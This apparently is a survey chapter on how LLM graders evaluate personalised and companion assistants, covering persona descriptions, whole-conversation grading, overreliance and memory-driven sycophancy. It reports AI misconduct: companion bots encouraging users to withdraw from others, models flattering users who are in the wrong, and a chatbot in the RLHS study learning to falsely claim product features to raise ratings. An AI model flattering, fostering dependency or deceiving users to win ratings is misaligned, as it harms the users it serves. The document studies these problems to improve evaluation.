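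*Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) compares language models playing a romantic partner with models playing a friend. Two outside models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, graded the conversations and rated the romantic role higher, while the human participants rated friendship higher. The two graders agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). The researchers attribute the difference to the graders attending to the visible quality of the replies, and the participants to what they expected from the relationship and how the conversation had felt. Neither set of ratings can be used to judge the accuracy of the other.

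## Can a persona description stand in for the relationship?

Six months of conversations take a long time to read and contain many private details, so a developer may prefer to give the grader a few lines describing the parties. Researchers often call this description a persona, but they use the word for three things that affect a grader differently.

### The user, the assistant and the grader

A persona can describe the user. For the pupil with the short story, it might read, "A 34-year-old nurse who writes fiction in the evenings and hopes to publish." This helps the grader judge whether the advice suits an amateur with little spare time. But it leaves out the pupil's request for unsoftened criticism, and the grader couldn't guess from it that the pupil had made one.

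A persona can also describe the assistant's role and character, as in "You are a writing coach. You are honest, patient and encouraging." The grader then knows that finding faults is part of the job. But the same description applies to all the coach's pupils, so it doesn't describe the coach's relationship with this one. A grader that takes "encouraging" literally may even mark the blunt reply down.

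Finally, a developer can give the grader a persona, such as "You are a demanding literary editor." This adds no information about the pupil or the coach. It may make the grader favor the blunt feedback that this pupil wants, but it will do the same when a nervous beginner submits a first story.

A persona description describes the user or the assistant to the grader, while a grader's persona is a role the grader takes on, such as a demanding editor. A developer can easily slip from one to the other. "The user is a nurse. Which reply is better for her?" describes the user, but with "You are a nurse. Which reply do you prefer?" the grader has to play her. This also changes the question, because the reply she would choose may not be the one that serves her best.

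### Guessing what a real person would choose

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier tested whether a model could predict people's choices from descriptions of them. The models they used are long out of date, but the study checked the predictions against what the people had said or chosen.

The personas came from four datasets. PRISM has detailed profiles of 1,500 people in 75 countries and their feedback on chatbot conversations. OpinionQA has answers to American opinion surveys and the respondents' demographics. The third dataset has people's written reactions to upsetting news articles, with their demographics and personality traits. The fourth has Reddit posts with attributes such as the writer's location and income. The grader read a persona and two responses and had to pick the one that matched the real person, so guessing would be right half the time.

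GPT-4 did best overall, with an average accuracy of 72.5 per cent. The researchers also asked it to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted ratings of about 80 or more as confident.

| Dataset | GPT-4's accuracy | Share of confident answers | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94.6% | 46% | about 94% |
| PRISM | 72.8% | 12% | about 90% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 16% | about 80% |
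| Reactions to news | 59.1% | 1% | 4 out of 4 |

The average overstates how well the method works. In the Reddit data, one response usually reveals a fact from the persona, much as "I love hiking" reveals that someone enjoys the outdoors. Without that dataset, the average falls to 65 per cent.

Dong and colleagues blame what they call persona sparsity: a description often lacks the facts that matter for the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in guessing what they like to drink. On 300 OpinionQA cases, GPT-4 was right 62.3 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of three crowd workers who had only the same personas to go on was right 63.3 per cent. Since the people and the model did about equally badly with the same text, the text is probably a large part of the problem, although crowd workers may not be the best human judges.

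Keeping only the confident answers makes the grader more reliable but leaves most cases without a usable score. On OpinionQA, a developer would have to discard 84 per cent of the judgments or grade those cases without context. The method also requires a model whose confidence reflects its accuracy. GPT-3.5 was confident about nearly every OpinionQA answer, and its confident answers were no more accurate than the rest.

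Even when a model's confidence is justified, it may have little to do with the person. When the researchers cut the PRISM personas down to the person's religion, GPT-4 was still confident in 92 cases, compared with 120 with the full persona. It was right in 88 per cent of those 92. They think one reply was often so much better that almost anyone would have preferred it. On OpinionQA, where the options are survey answers and neither is better written, the same cut reduced the number of confident answers from 480 to 10.

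### Famous people and private ones

If sparse descriptions are the problem, a model should judge more accurately on behalf of people who are well covered in its training data. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset built around 50 public figures, including celebrities and politicians. GPT-4 wrote questions each person might ask an assistant, then predicted which reply the person would like best.

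To check GPT-4's choices, nine friends of the researchers did the same task for five of the figures, with ten questions and two annotators per figure. They agreed with GPT-4 an average of 78 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest for Donald Trump, at 95 per cent, and lowest for Joe Biden and Ellen DeGeneres, at 70 per cent.

None of the five took part, so the 78 per cent measures how often two outsiders make the same guess. The instructions also encouraged agreement, because annotators were supposed to assume that people like replies that support their known views, and not to "overthink" whether someone might want to hear the other side. That rule is especially unsuitable for judging candor. A senator who wanted an assistant to find flaws in her speech would be recorded as preferring praise, and the human and the model could agree on that mistake.

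The result is even harder to extend to private users. The researchers chose famous people so that GPT-4's training data would include information about them. The model can draw on years of Trump's speeches and interviews, but it has no information linked to the name of the nurse who writes short stories. Information about famous people can also be out of date. GPT-4 chose DeGeneres to represent vegans, although she had stopped being one after 2020. A private user's tastes can change too, and there will be no public reports of the change.

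Tang and colleagues also tried doing without the names, which is closer to a developer's situation with ordinary users. GPT-4 wrote a description of each person from a few of the replies they supposedly preferred. Its description of the actor Ian McKellen placed him in the "elderly community" and missed his activism in the queer community. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, the inferred descriptions scored 0.29 when compared with an accurate description of the right person and 0.26 when compared with one of someone else in the dataset.

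These rough descriptions were still of some use. When the researchers trained a model on many people's preferences with the descriptions attached, it got better at favouring the replies GPT-4 had picked for people outside its training data. Shared words are a crude measure, and a description can miss most of a person's life while getting one relevant preference right. But because GPT-4 also supplied the labels, the improvement shows that the model learned to match GPT-4's choices for these people, which may differ from their own.

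### What personalised reward models can do now

Newer graders have been tested on a larger scale, though again with constructed replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question has a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it, and the reward model has to prefer the first.

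Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate grader, scoring between 72 and 76 per cent depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67 and 74 per cent, and GPT-5.1 between 65 and 71. Five smaller reward models the researchers trained for personalisation scored between 49 and 68 per cent. Some of these methods normally learn from several questions per user, so a benchmark with only one puts them at a disadvantage.

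The graders knew nothing about the user, so these figures don't measure how well graders use such knowledge. The researchers left the profiles out of the main test because ordinary reward models have not learned to read them. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to the overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. General quality probably helped too, since human raters gave the preferred replies about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6. A grader could therefore sometimes pick the right reply just because it was better. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it was judging text it had written.

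The researchers then added the profile, up to ten of the user's earlier questions with the background the user had given, and accuracy fell. Next, they trained a separate model, a planner, to read the profile and the new question and list what the user would probably want from the answer. When the graders used this list instead of the raw profile, their accuracy returned to its earlier level and often exceeded it. With the user's real list, their accuracy was nearly perfect.

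The hard step is therefore turning facts about a person into a standard for the reply. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues likewise found that graders did better with a stated criterion than with an account of the user's situation. From "a nurse who writes fiction in the evenings", a planner might reasonably produce "suggests revisions that fit into short sessions". It could produce "criticises without softening" only if the profile included the pupil's request or if it guessed.

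It is also unclear whether reward models that score better on this benchmark train better assistants. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to train a small assistant and ranked the results. The benchmark's ranking of the six correlated at 0.37 with the ranking after training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance, though Ma and colleagues present it as strong support.

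### The assistant's character on paper

Developers' character specifications are the most detailed descriptions of an assistant. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". OpenAI writes in its Model Spec that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". By either standard, the assistant should not tell the pupil that a story with three serious faults is ready to submit.

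Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, not just what they want at the moment. Anthropic distinguishes those Claude acts for from other people Claude deals with. A business that builds on Claude may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests.

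A grader who applied this to the piano sale could fault the seller's assistant for lying to the buyer, but not for failing to argue the buyer's case. The grader would also need to see the operator's instructions to know that the assistant works for the seller.

Developers can use a specification for grading in two ways. They can give the grader a sentence as a principle and ask which of two replies fits it better. Or they can work out what the sentence requires in a particular conversation and write a rubric, as OpenAI does for its Model Spec tests. For the short story, Anthropic's phrase about diplomatic honesty might become three criteria:

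- The reply identifies the three serious faults (essential, 1.0).
- It does not suggest that the story is ready (a pitfall to avoid, 0.9).
- It puts the criticism diplomatically (important, 0.7).

Under the formula Gunjal and colleagues use, the blunt reply meets the first two criteria and scores 1.9 / 2.6, or 0.73. A tactful reply that identifies the same faults scores 1.0. This ranking is reasonable for a newcomer, but for the pupil it goes against Anthropic's constitution, which allows users to ask for blunt or harsh feedback.

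A third criterion based on the user's request would remove the conflict, but only if the grader knew what the request was. Even if Anthropic's specification says that users' requests count, it can't list in advance what each user will request.

### Strict graders and lenient ones

Changing the grader's persona is the easiest of these interventions, because it takes one sentence and no information about anybody. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured its effect on five small language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models decided whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 64,824 answers under each persona, once with a one-word verdict and once after reasoning at length.

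The "lenient" persona was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, and the "strict" one was a highly critical academic reviewer. With one-word verdicts, the lenient persona cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8 to 76.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model began to accept wrong answers if the attempt was reasonable. The strict persona cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6 to 75.7 per cent when the model reasoned at length, apparently because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers. With one-word verdicts, its accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

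The personas had little effect on stronger models. With one-word verdicts, none of the six changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B or Phi-4 by more than about a third of a percentage point. The personas helped one of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B, which gave more accurate one-word verdicts with each of the six than with no persona.

In this experiment, the ideal grader would ignore its persona, because an answer either matches the reference or it doesn't. Tact has no reference answer, and a developer who asks for a stricter grader presumably wants different scores. The stronger models' stable scores are reassuring for grading arithmetic, but their implications for grading candor are unclear. These models may have ignored the persona because it was irrelevant to the task, or they may respond little to personas in general. Alloula and colleagues' finding that graders kept applying their own idea of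 "safe" makes the second possibility worth testing. Laddha and colleagues did not try the personas on open-ended scoring, where the two explanations would predict different results.

A grader that did follow its persona would apply it to everyone. Suppose a strict grader gives the coach's blunt reply 9 out of 10, the score it deserves from the pupil's point of view. The grader will also give 9 to an identical reply to a newcomer, when an informed grader would have given that reply 2.

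The same limit applies when the persona takes part in writing the reply. In *Persona-judge* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues have one copy of a model draft a few words at a time while a second copy, prompted with a different preference, accepts or rejects them. If the drafting copy gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the judging copy gives it only 0.1, the judging copy accepts it one time in four. The copies then swap roles. In most tests, GPT-4 preferred the results to those from putting all the preferences in one prompt. But the preferences were qualities such as "creative", "touching" and "vivid", and Zhang and colleagues leave more complex ones unresolved. An example of a more complex preference would be "blunt with this pupil because they asked, but gentle with newcomers".

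### The people who don't fit the description

A description narrows the range of users a grader has to consider, but the grader still has to average over everyone who fits it. The invented example about training shows how this can go wrong. There, 40 per cent of the people who asked about a story were coached users who wanted bluntness. Suppose the grader now learns that the user takes writing lessons and hopes to publish, and that among such people the share is 70 per cent. With the same scores as before, the averages are

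blunt: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9

middling: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7

gentle: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5.

Without the description, training favoured the middling reply for everybody. With it, training favours the blunt reply for everyone who takes lessons and hopes to publish. The average value to this group rises by only 0.2 points. The 70 per cent who wanted bluntness gain 2 points each, while the other 30 per cent lose 4, because their reply is now worth 2 to them instead of 6. The grader has more accurate information than before, but these people get worse replies because they aren't typical of the group.

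The proportions in this example are correct, but in practice the grader has to guess them, and many personas consist largely of traits that invite stereotypes. When Dong and colleagues reduced their personas to three important features, they kept education, location and ethnicity. A grader told that the pupil is a 70-year-old woman may reward a gentle reply on the assumption that older women want one. If she is the pupil who asked for unsoftened criticism, she would have been better off with a grader that wasn't told her age.

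A short description such as "This assistant acts for the seller" can be enough for judging partiality, which depends mainly on the role. Bluntness depends more on what the two parties have agreed, and two pupils with the same age, job and ambitions may have made opposite requests about how blunt the assistant should be.

A developer could add the user's earlier request to the persona description: "A 34-year-old nurse who writes fiction and asked in March for blunt criticism." The grader would then have the most important fact, but it would come from the record of the relationship, not from a general account of nurses or writers.

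Without such a fact, the grader could at least answer "can't tell" to a criterion about tone instead of guessing from the pupil's age or job. In training, the developer could then leave that criterion out of the reward, so that the assistant would not learn from the grader's guesses to be gentler with nurses, for example. GPT-4 was less confident on OpinionQA when it knew only a person's religion, which suggests that a capable model can sometimes recognise when a description contains too little information.

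## What does grading whole conversations add?

A persona description leaves out what the user and the assistant have said to each other. Multi-turn grading, which means scoring a whole conversation or several sessions instead of one reply, gives the grader some of that history. It also lets the grader judge the combined effect of many replies, which can differ from the effect of any one of them.

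### Three ways to score a conversation

A grader can read the whole conversation and score only the last reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tried this with two-question conversations. When the researchers split the questions into separate prompts, the grader struggled to find the earlier reply that the second question referred to. Showing the whole conversation and asking the grader to focus on the second question greatly reduced the problem. This method would help the writing pupil if the request for blunt criticism came earlier in the same conversation.

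A grader can score every reply and take the average, or give one score to the whole conversation. These two methods can disagree sharply. Suppose a user of a companion app mentions turning down ten invitations from friends over one long chat. Each time, the assistant replies with something like "That sounds draining. A quiet night in is fine." Each reply is kind and reasonable on its own, and a grader might give it 8 out of 10, so the average is 8. A grader who reads all ten exchanges sees someone withdrawing from their friends with the assistant's steady approval, and might give the conversation 3.

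Now suppose another assistant offers the same comfort nine times, but once writes, "You've turned Sam down four times now, and you usually enjoy seeing him. Could you go for an hour?" A grader who sees only that exchange might find the reply pushy and give it 6. The average falls from 8 to 7.8, so the better conversation ranks below the worse one. Using the lowest score instead would widen the gap, to 6 against 8.

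Showing the grader everything that came before each reply helps, because the grader can then mark down the seventh "quiet night in". But the early replies still score well, because they were harmless when the assistant wrote them. If the first six replies score 8 and the last four score 3, the average is 6.0, twice the score of 3 for the whole conversation.

Averaging the scores of individual replies can also penalise tactful candor. Someone whose partner has just left may need comfort in the first reply and honesty about their own part in the quarrel in the third. A rubric that demands that honesty in every reply would fail the first two.

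### Signs of overreliance in donated conversations

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that one supportive reply may be appropriate, but repeated replies that reinforce withdrawal from other people may strengthen an unhealthy reliance on the AI. They studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, excluding any that were only fictional role-play.

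Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance on an AI for emotional support that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Three to five of them read each conversation, and a label was kept if a majority agreed on it. Their agreement before discussion had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 across the labels. Agreement was far lower among the DUO outsiders who read whole dialogues and guessed how much the user liked them, presumably because defined behaviours are easier to agree on than someone else's enjoyment.

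At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 conversations, or 63.2 per cent, but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user turns, or 9.8 per cent. A grader who saw one random user turn would therefore find no sign about 90 per cent of the time. If turns were independent, the chance of finding at least one sign in ten turns would be

1 − 0.902^10 ≈ 0.64.

Turns are not independent. Five conversations contained 60.7 per cent of all the turns with signs, and 42 conversations contained none. Ten turns from a randomly chosen conversation can't have a 64 per cent chance of revealing a sign, because only 63 per cent of conversations show one even when read in full. The number of turns a grader needs depends on the user. The typical conversation with any signs had them in only four turns.

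The definition of a sign is broad. The sign found in the most conversations, 58, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". The sign with the most occurrences overall was sharing details of one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues don't consider either harmful in itself. The sign closest to the withdrawal example, a user saying they have no need to talk to others, appeared in only five conversations, once in each.

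The annotators separately looked for relational harm, an adverse outcome linked to the user's relationship with the AI, and found it in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent). Most of it was dependency or negative emotion, such as distress or anger. Dependence on the AI counts as both a sign of overreliance and a harm, so the two categories overlap by definition. The study also can't show that overreliance caused any of the harm.

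These labels describe what users did and felt, so they don't measure the quality of the assistant's replies. One user expressed despair after her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. The annotators recorded a harm, yet most rubrics would reward the suggestion. A developer who trained an assistant to avoid every conversation with such a label might teach it to stop recommending therapists.

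Automatic graders found most of the behaviours when they could read up to five turns on either side. At least one setup performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14, but every setup missed all the examples of the two rarest, one of which was having no need to talk to others. The task was also easier in the test sets than in real use, because one turn in five contained the behaviour. If a grader caught 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other turns, 82 per cent of its flags in the test sets would be correct. Trusting the AI's personal advice, one of the more common behaviours, occurred only 201 times in the full set of conversations, so only about 22 per cent of the flags for it there would be correct.

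### Longer tests find more failures

Researchers have used simulated users to see how an assistant's conduct changes as a conversation gets longer. For *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation, control and encouragement of self-harm. Each setting has a user with a background, a companion character suited to that user, and a situation likely to provoke the harm. One language model plays the user and applies pressure. The model under test plays the companion and is not told what the test is about. A third model reads the conversation and judges it safe or unsafe. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

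The researchers generated separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns with ten models. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.80 per cent at one turn to 19.71 per cent at three, 25.08 per cent at five and 28.14 per cent at seven. At seven turns, individual models ranged from 5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 58 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 84 per cent had a safe first reply, and 44 per cent became unsafe only after the third reply.

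A conversation counts as unsafe if the companion shows the harmful behaviour in any reply, so a seven-turn conversation gives it seven chances to fail. The rise therefore doesn't show that models behave worse as a conversation goes on. If every reply carried an independent 9.8 per cent risk, about 51 per cent of the seven-turn conversations would be unsafe, compared with the 28 per cent observed. Some settings and models are much riskier than others, which would keep the rate below 51 per cent. The simulated user may also have applied less pressure at the start when it had more time, as only about 5 per cent of the seven-turn conversations became unsafe at the first reply, roughly half the rate in the one-turn tests.

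*CompanionSafe* is therefore good evidence for testing long conversations, but weaker evidence for giving each one a single overall score. A grader who read each reply together with the conversation before it might have caught the same failures.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) graded Replika's replies one by one in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder, or an "incel" identity, which is associated with misogynistic beliefs. Each simulated user had 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges with Replika, then went through scenarios of up to 15 turns. The study used 25 different scenarios and 1,674 exchanges in all. GPT-5 labelled each reply harmful or harmless, considering the user's preceding message and the situation. Its labels matched human labels in 86.8 per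 cent of the 250 exchanges checked.

The paper reports an overall harm rate of 15.2 per cent, though its figures for each group imply about 14 per cent. In the scenario where a depressed user withdraws from other people, 46.9 per cent of the replies were harmful. One harmful reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." When the researchers repeated the study on Character.AI, the overall rate was 35.7 per cent.

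About nine in ten of Replika's replies were supportive or echoed the user. These replies were harmful 72 per cent of the time when the user had just said they intended to do something risky, but rarely when the user had said something neutral or constructive. The same supportive reply can be harmful or harmless depending on the message before it, so seeing even one preceding turn helps a grader.

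A grader can fault "You don't need anyone else" without reading the rest of the conversation, because it openly encourages withdrawal. A reply like "A quiet night in is fine" looks harmless on its own, but several such replies can add up to something worse. Juneja and Lomidze didn't give each whole conversation its own score, so their results can't show how often this happens.

### Can a grader find the one bad reply?

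A grader given a whole conversation has to notice the part that matters. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a scientific paper or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations and planted one flaw in one reply of the worse one. For instance, the assistant might contradict what it said earlier or fail to follow an instruction from the start of the conversation. A grader got credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the flawed reply and the type of flaw.

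The study rated 21 graders and 652 pairs on a single scale, like the one used for chess players. The chance that a grader with rating G gets full credit on a pair with difficulty D is

1 / (1 + 10^((D − G)/400)).

Among the seven types of flaw, the hardest to identify was answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, with a median difficulty of 1525. Invented answers were among the easiest, at 849. The formula converts these numbers into estimated chances of full credit.

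| Grader | Rating | Failure to ask (1525) | Invented answer (849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The best grader was therefore reliable even on a typical example of the hardest flaw, while the weakest almost never got full credit on one. The estimates leave out pairs that every grader got right or every grader got wrong. They also depend on who wrote the conversations. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third on a new set that it wrote itself, and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The other graders kept nearly the same order.

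Graders were less able to turn the differences they detected into scores for single conversations. They rated each conversation in 100 of the pairs separately, on a scale of 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation over 4 points higher than the flawed one, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest graders. Training on those three graders' scores would reward an assistant that follows its instructions only slightly more than one that forgets them.

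Forgetting an early instruction is similar to softening criticism after a pupil has asked for bluntness. But these conversations are about documents rather than relationships, and the researchers removed any pair with more than one flaw. A grader could get a perfect score on this test and still miss the problem with the ten comforting replies, because no single reply is flawed.

### From one score to a single reply

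Reinforcement learning can compare whole conversations in the same way as single replies. Training then makes every reply in a conversation more likely if the conversation scores above its group's average, and less likely if it scores below. It is difficult to work out how much each reply contributed to the score, a problem called credit assignment.

For example, suppose four conversations with the user who avoids friends score 9, 8, 4 and 3, an average of 6. In the conversations that scored 9 and 3, the assistant suggested seeing Sam for an hour. Training makes the suggestion more likely because the 9 is 3 points above average, then less likely by the same amount because the 3 is 3 points below. These changes cancel out, so they give no information about whether the suggestion helped. Over many conversations, the effects of chance pairings like these average out. But in longer conversations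 more replies share each score, so training is likely to need more conversations.

If one reply is clearly at fault, the grader can point to it. Liao and colleagues relied on such replies to train a detector of harmful companion replies. They cut each unsafe conversation just after the first offending reply to make an unsafe example, and just before it to make a safe one. On their own test set, the detector was 73.5 per cent accurate, compared with 46.7 per cent for the model they started from. This method doesn't work for ten replies that are harmful only in combination, because the conversation has no clear point at which to cut.

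Another solution is to judge a reply by what tends to follow it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is

average of R(history + reply + simulated continuation),

where R scores the whole conversation. It adds a measure of success at the task to a language model's rating of how engaging or interactive the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. If the suggestion about Sam leads to continuations that score 7, 8 and 3, it earns 6. If "a quiet night in is fine" leads to 6, 5 and 4, it earns 5, even if users would have liked it more at the time.

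Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to help with documents, code and maths. Its accuracy on hard maths problems was 11.0 per cent before training, 12.5 per cent when they only prompted it to ask questions, and 16.5 per cent after training. On document editing, rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

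These tasks have an end point, such as a finished article or a correct solution, but companionship does not. The simulations also covered at most three turns ahead, too few to show a friendship fading. A reward for engagement could favour the wrong assistant, because a user with nobody else to talk to may be very engaged. The length penalty works against this, but a developer of companion apps would need to replace the engagement rating with a measure closer to the user's wellbeing.

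*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) addresses the related problem that people rate advice before they know how it turned out. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a simulated customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The customer asks questions, then buys one product or none. With ordinary feedback, the rating comes right after this decision. With hindsight feedback, a language model first simulates what happens next, for example that the customer finds the new television lacks the resolution they needed, and the rating comes afterwards.

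The researchers also scored how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. The score for a suitable purchase is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays 1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs 800 gets 0.8.

When a model was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training, but the real benefit to customers fell below zero. The model learned, for instance, to claim that two televisions had a resolution that neither had. A model trained on hindsight ratings truthfully said that none of the televisions had it. With hindsight training, both satisfaction and real benefit rose. People in an online study also got better results from the hindsight model and were more satisfied with it.

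The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A false claim about the television raises the customer's hopes but doesn't change the simulated television, so the chatbot gains nothing by it. Liang and colleagues show in theory that this holds even if the chatbot's own model simulates the outcome, and even if the simulation contains errors.

For the user who avoids friends, a hindsight rating would have to come after a simulated month in which Sam either keeps calling or gives up. The simulating model can get a television's resolution from a product list, but it would have to guess how a friendship will go. If it overpredicts conflict between people, as the models in Rai and colleagues' study did, it might train the assistant to favor staying at home.

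### What simulated users and transcripts leave out

Most of this evidence depends on simulated users, who differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. Liao and colleagues compared several models in the role of the user and chose the one that provoked the most failures. This suits a stress test, but their failure rates don't estimate how often real users encounter harm. Juneja and Lomidze had their simulated users fill in clinical questionnaires, and all scored in the severe or clinical range. That confirms the model followed its description, but a person with depression may not write the way a model playing that role does.

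Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users wrote an average of 34 words per message, while the real users in the collection Nguyen and colleagues drew on averaged 20.5 and varied much more in length. The companions' replies averaged 38 words in both cases. Graders tested on simulated users may be unprepared for someone who answers "idk" six times in a row, though the comparison is rough because the topics and users weren't matched.

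The other comparison comes from Liao and colleagues' detector, which they trained on simulated conversations. Its average F1 across the types of harm, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 68 on simulated conversations but 42 on a set of real ones. The model they started from scored only 23 on the real set. Part of the detector's drop may come from differences in how the two sets define and label harm.

Real conversations take a long time to grade. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators labelled 12,726 user turns. At the collection's average message lengths, those turns and the companions' replies come to about 745,000 words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them once, and at least three people read each conversation. The users who donate conversations may also be unusual. Of the 303 users in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their conversations, and 37 of those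 provided only screenshots of fragments.

Even a complete conversation omits earlier sessions, such as the one in March when the pupil asked for blunt criticism. Half of the users whose records had usable dates had two sessions or fewer, so annotators had little chance to see reliance grow. They recorded compulsive return to the AI only once in the collection, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the annotators may have missed behaviour that shows only across sessions.

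Usage records could fill part of that gap. Without reading any messages, a developer can see that someone opens the app at three every morning. But the records don't show whether that person still has dinner with their sister on Sundays, and the conversation shows it only if the person mentions it.

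## Can knowing the relationship mislead a grader, and how can this be tested?

A user writes, "I've told my sister I won't come to her wedding unless she uninvites Mark. Was I wrong?" The assistant replies, "You know what you need, and anyone who loves you will respect it." A grader who knows nothing about the user or the assistant will probably call this flattery. If told that the assistant is a companion the user has talked to every evening for a year, the same grader may call the reply warm. Similarly, a grader who learns that the piano seller's assistant works for the seller may excuse a lie to the buyer as loyalty.

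Relational context can change what the assistant writes, and it can also change how the grader scores the same reply. A developer who gives the same history to the assistant and the grader will have trouble telling these effects apart. If the average score rises from 6 to 7, the replies may have improved, or the grader may have become more lenient.

### When the assistant knows the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how a user's chat history affects a model's replies. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then put ten personal dilemmas to five models, with and without each student's history. They adapted the dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted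 as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 per cent of a sample.

Without any history, the share of sycophantic replies ranged from 30 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from the conversations, raised the share by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The paper gives the increases in the form "+45%", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. That would take Gemini from 30 to about 44 per cent, but the estimated increase takes it past 70.

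The full conversations had much less effect than the profiles on most of the models. They added 25 points for Llama, 12 for Gemini and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and made no significant difference for Claude. Jain and colleagues delivered the profiles with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Unrelated conversations with no details about the student still added between 5 and 15 points for three of the models. The researchers also measured how well two of the models understood a student's personality, and found that this made no significant difference. The results therefore don't show that models flatter people more because they know them better.

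When the models explained political topics, the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Giving the models the students' conversations had no significant effect by itself, but the match improved by a quarter to half a point when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, also found that a short memory can do more harm than a full history. In their simulated conversations, a user expresses a mistaken belief, and the model later answers a related multiple-choice question. The researchers took the questions that a model got right without any history and counted how often it switched to the option that fitted the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time with the full conversation, but 41.2 per cent with short notes from Mem0,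 a commercial memory system. On science questions, the figures were only 1.1 and 3.5 per cent.

Mem0 tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's correction. When Bensal and colleagues replaced its notes with a summary of both sides, the rate on moral questions fell to 12.8 per cent. It also fell sharply, to 6.9 per cent, when the user had accepted the assistant's criticism during the conversation. A lenient grader can't explain these differences, because the researchers fixed the correct answers in advance. In a separate memory test, they used multiple-choice questions partly to avoid a model grader, which might also be sycophantic.

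A developer who wants to give a grader context with little effort may well pass it the assistant's memory notes. Suppose the notes on the writing pupil include "Believes the story is finished" but omit that the coach listed three faults in May. The grader might then take "Yes, send it off" as consistent with the coaching, when it contradicts what the coach said.

Failure rates are far higher in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models lists of invented memories about a user, followed by questions that called for an objective answer. On the 200 cases designed to test sycophancy, the median failure rate was above 97 per cent. This doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail. A case also counted as a failure if any one of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2 did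 best, failing 59 per cent of the cases by that rule and 36 per cent when it had only one attempt.

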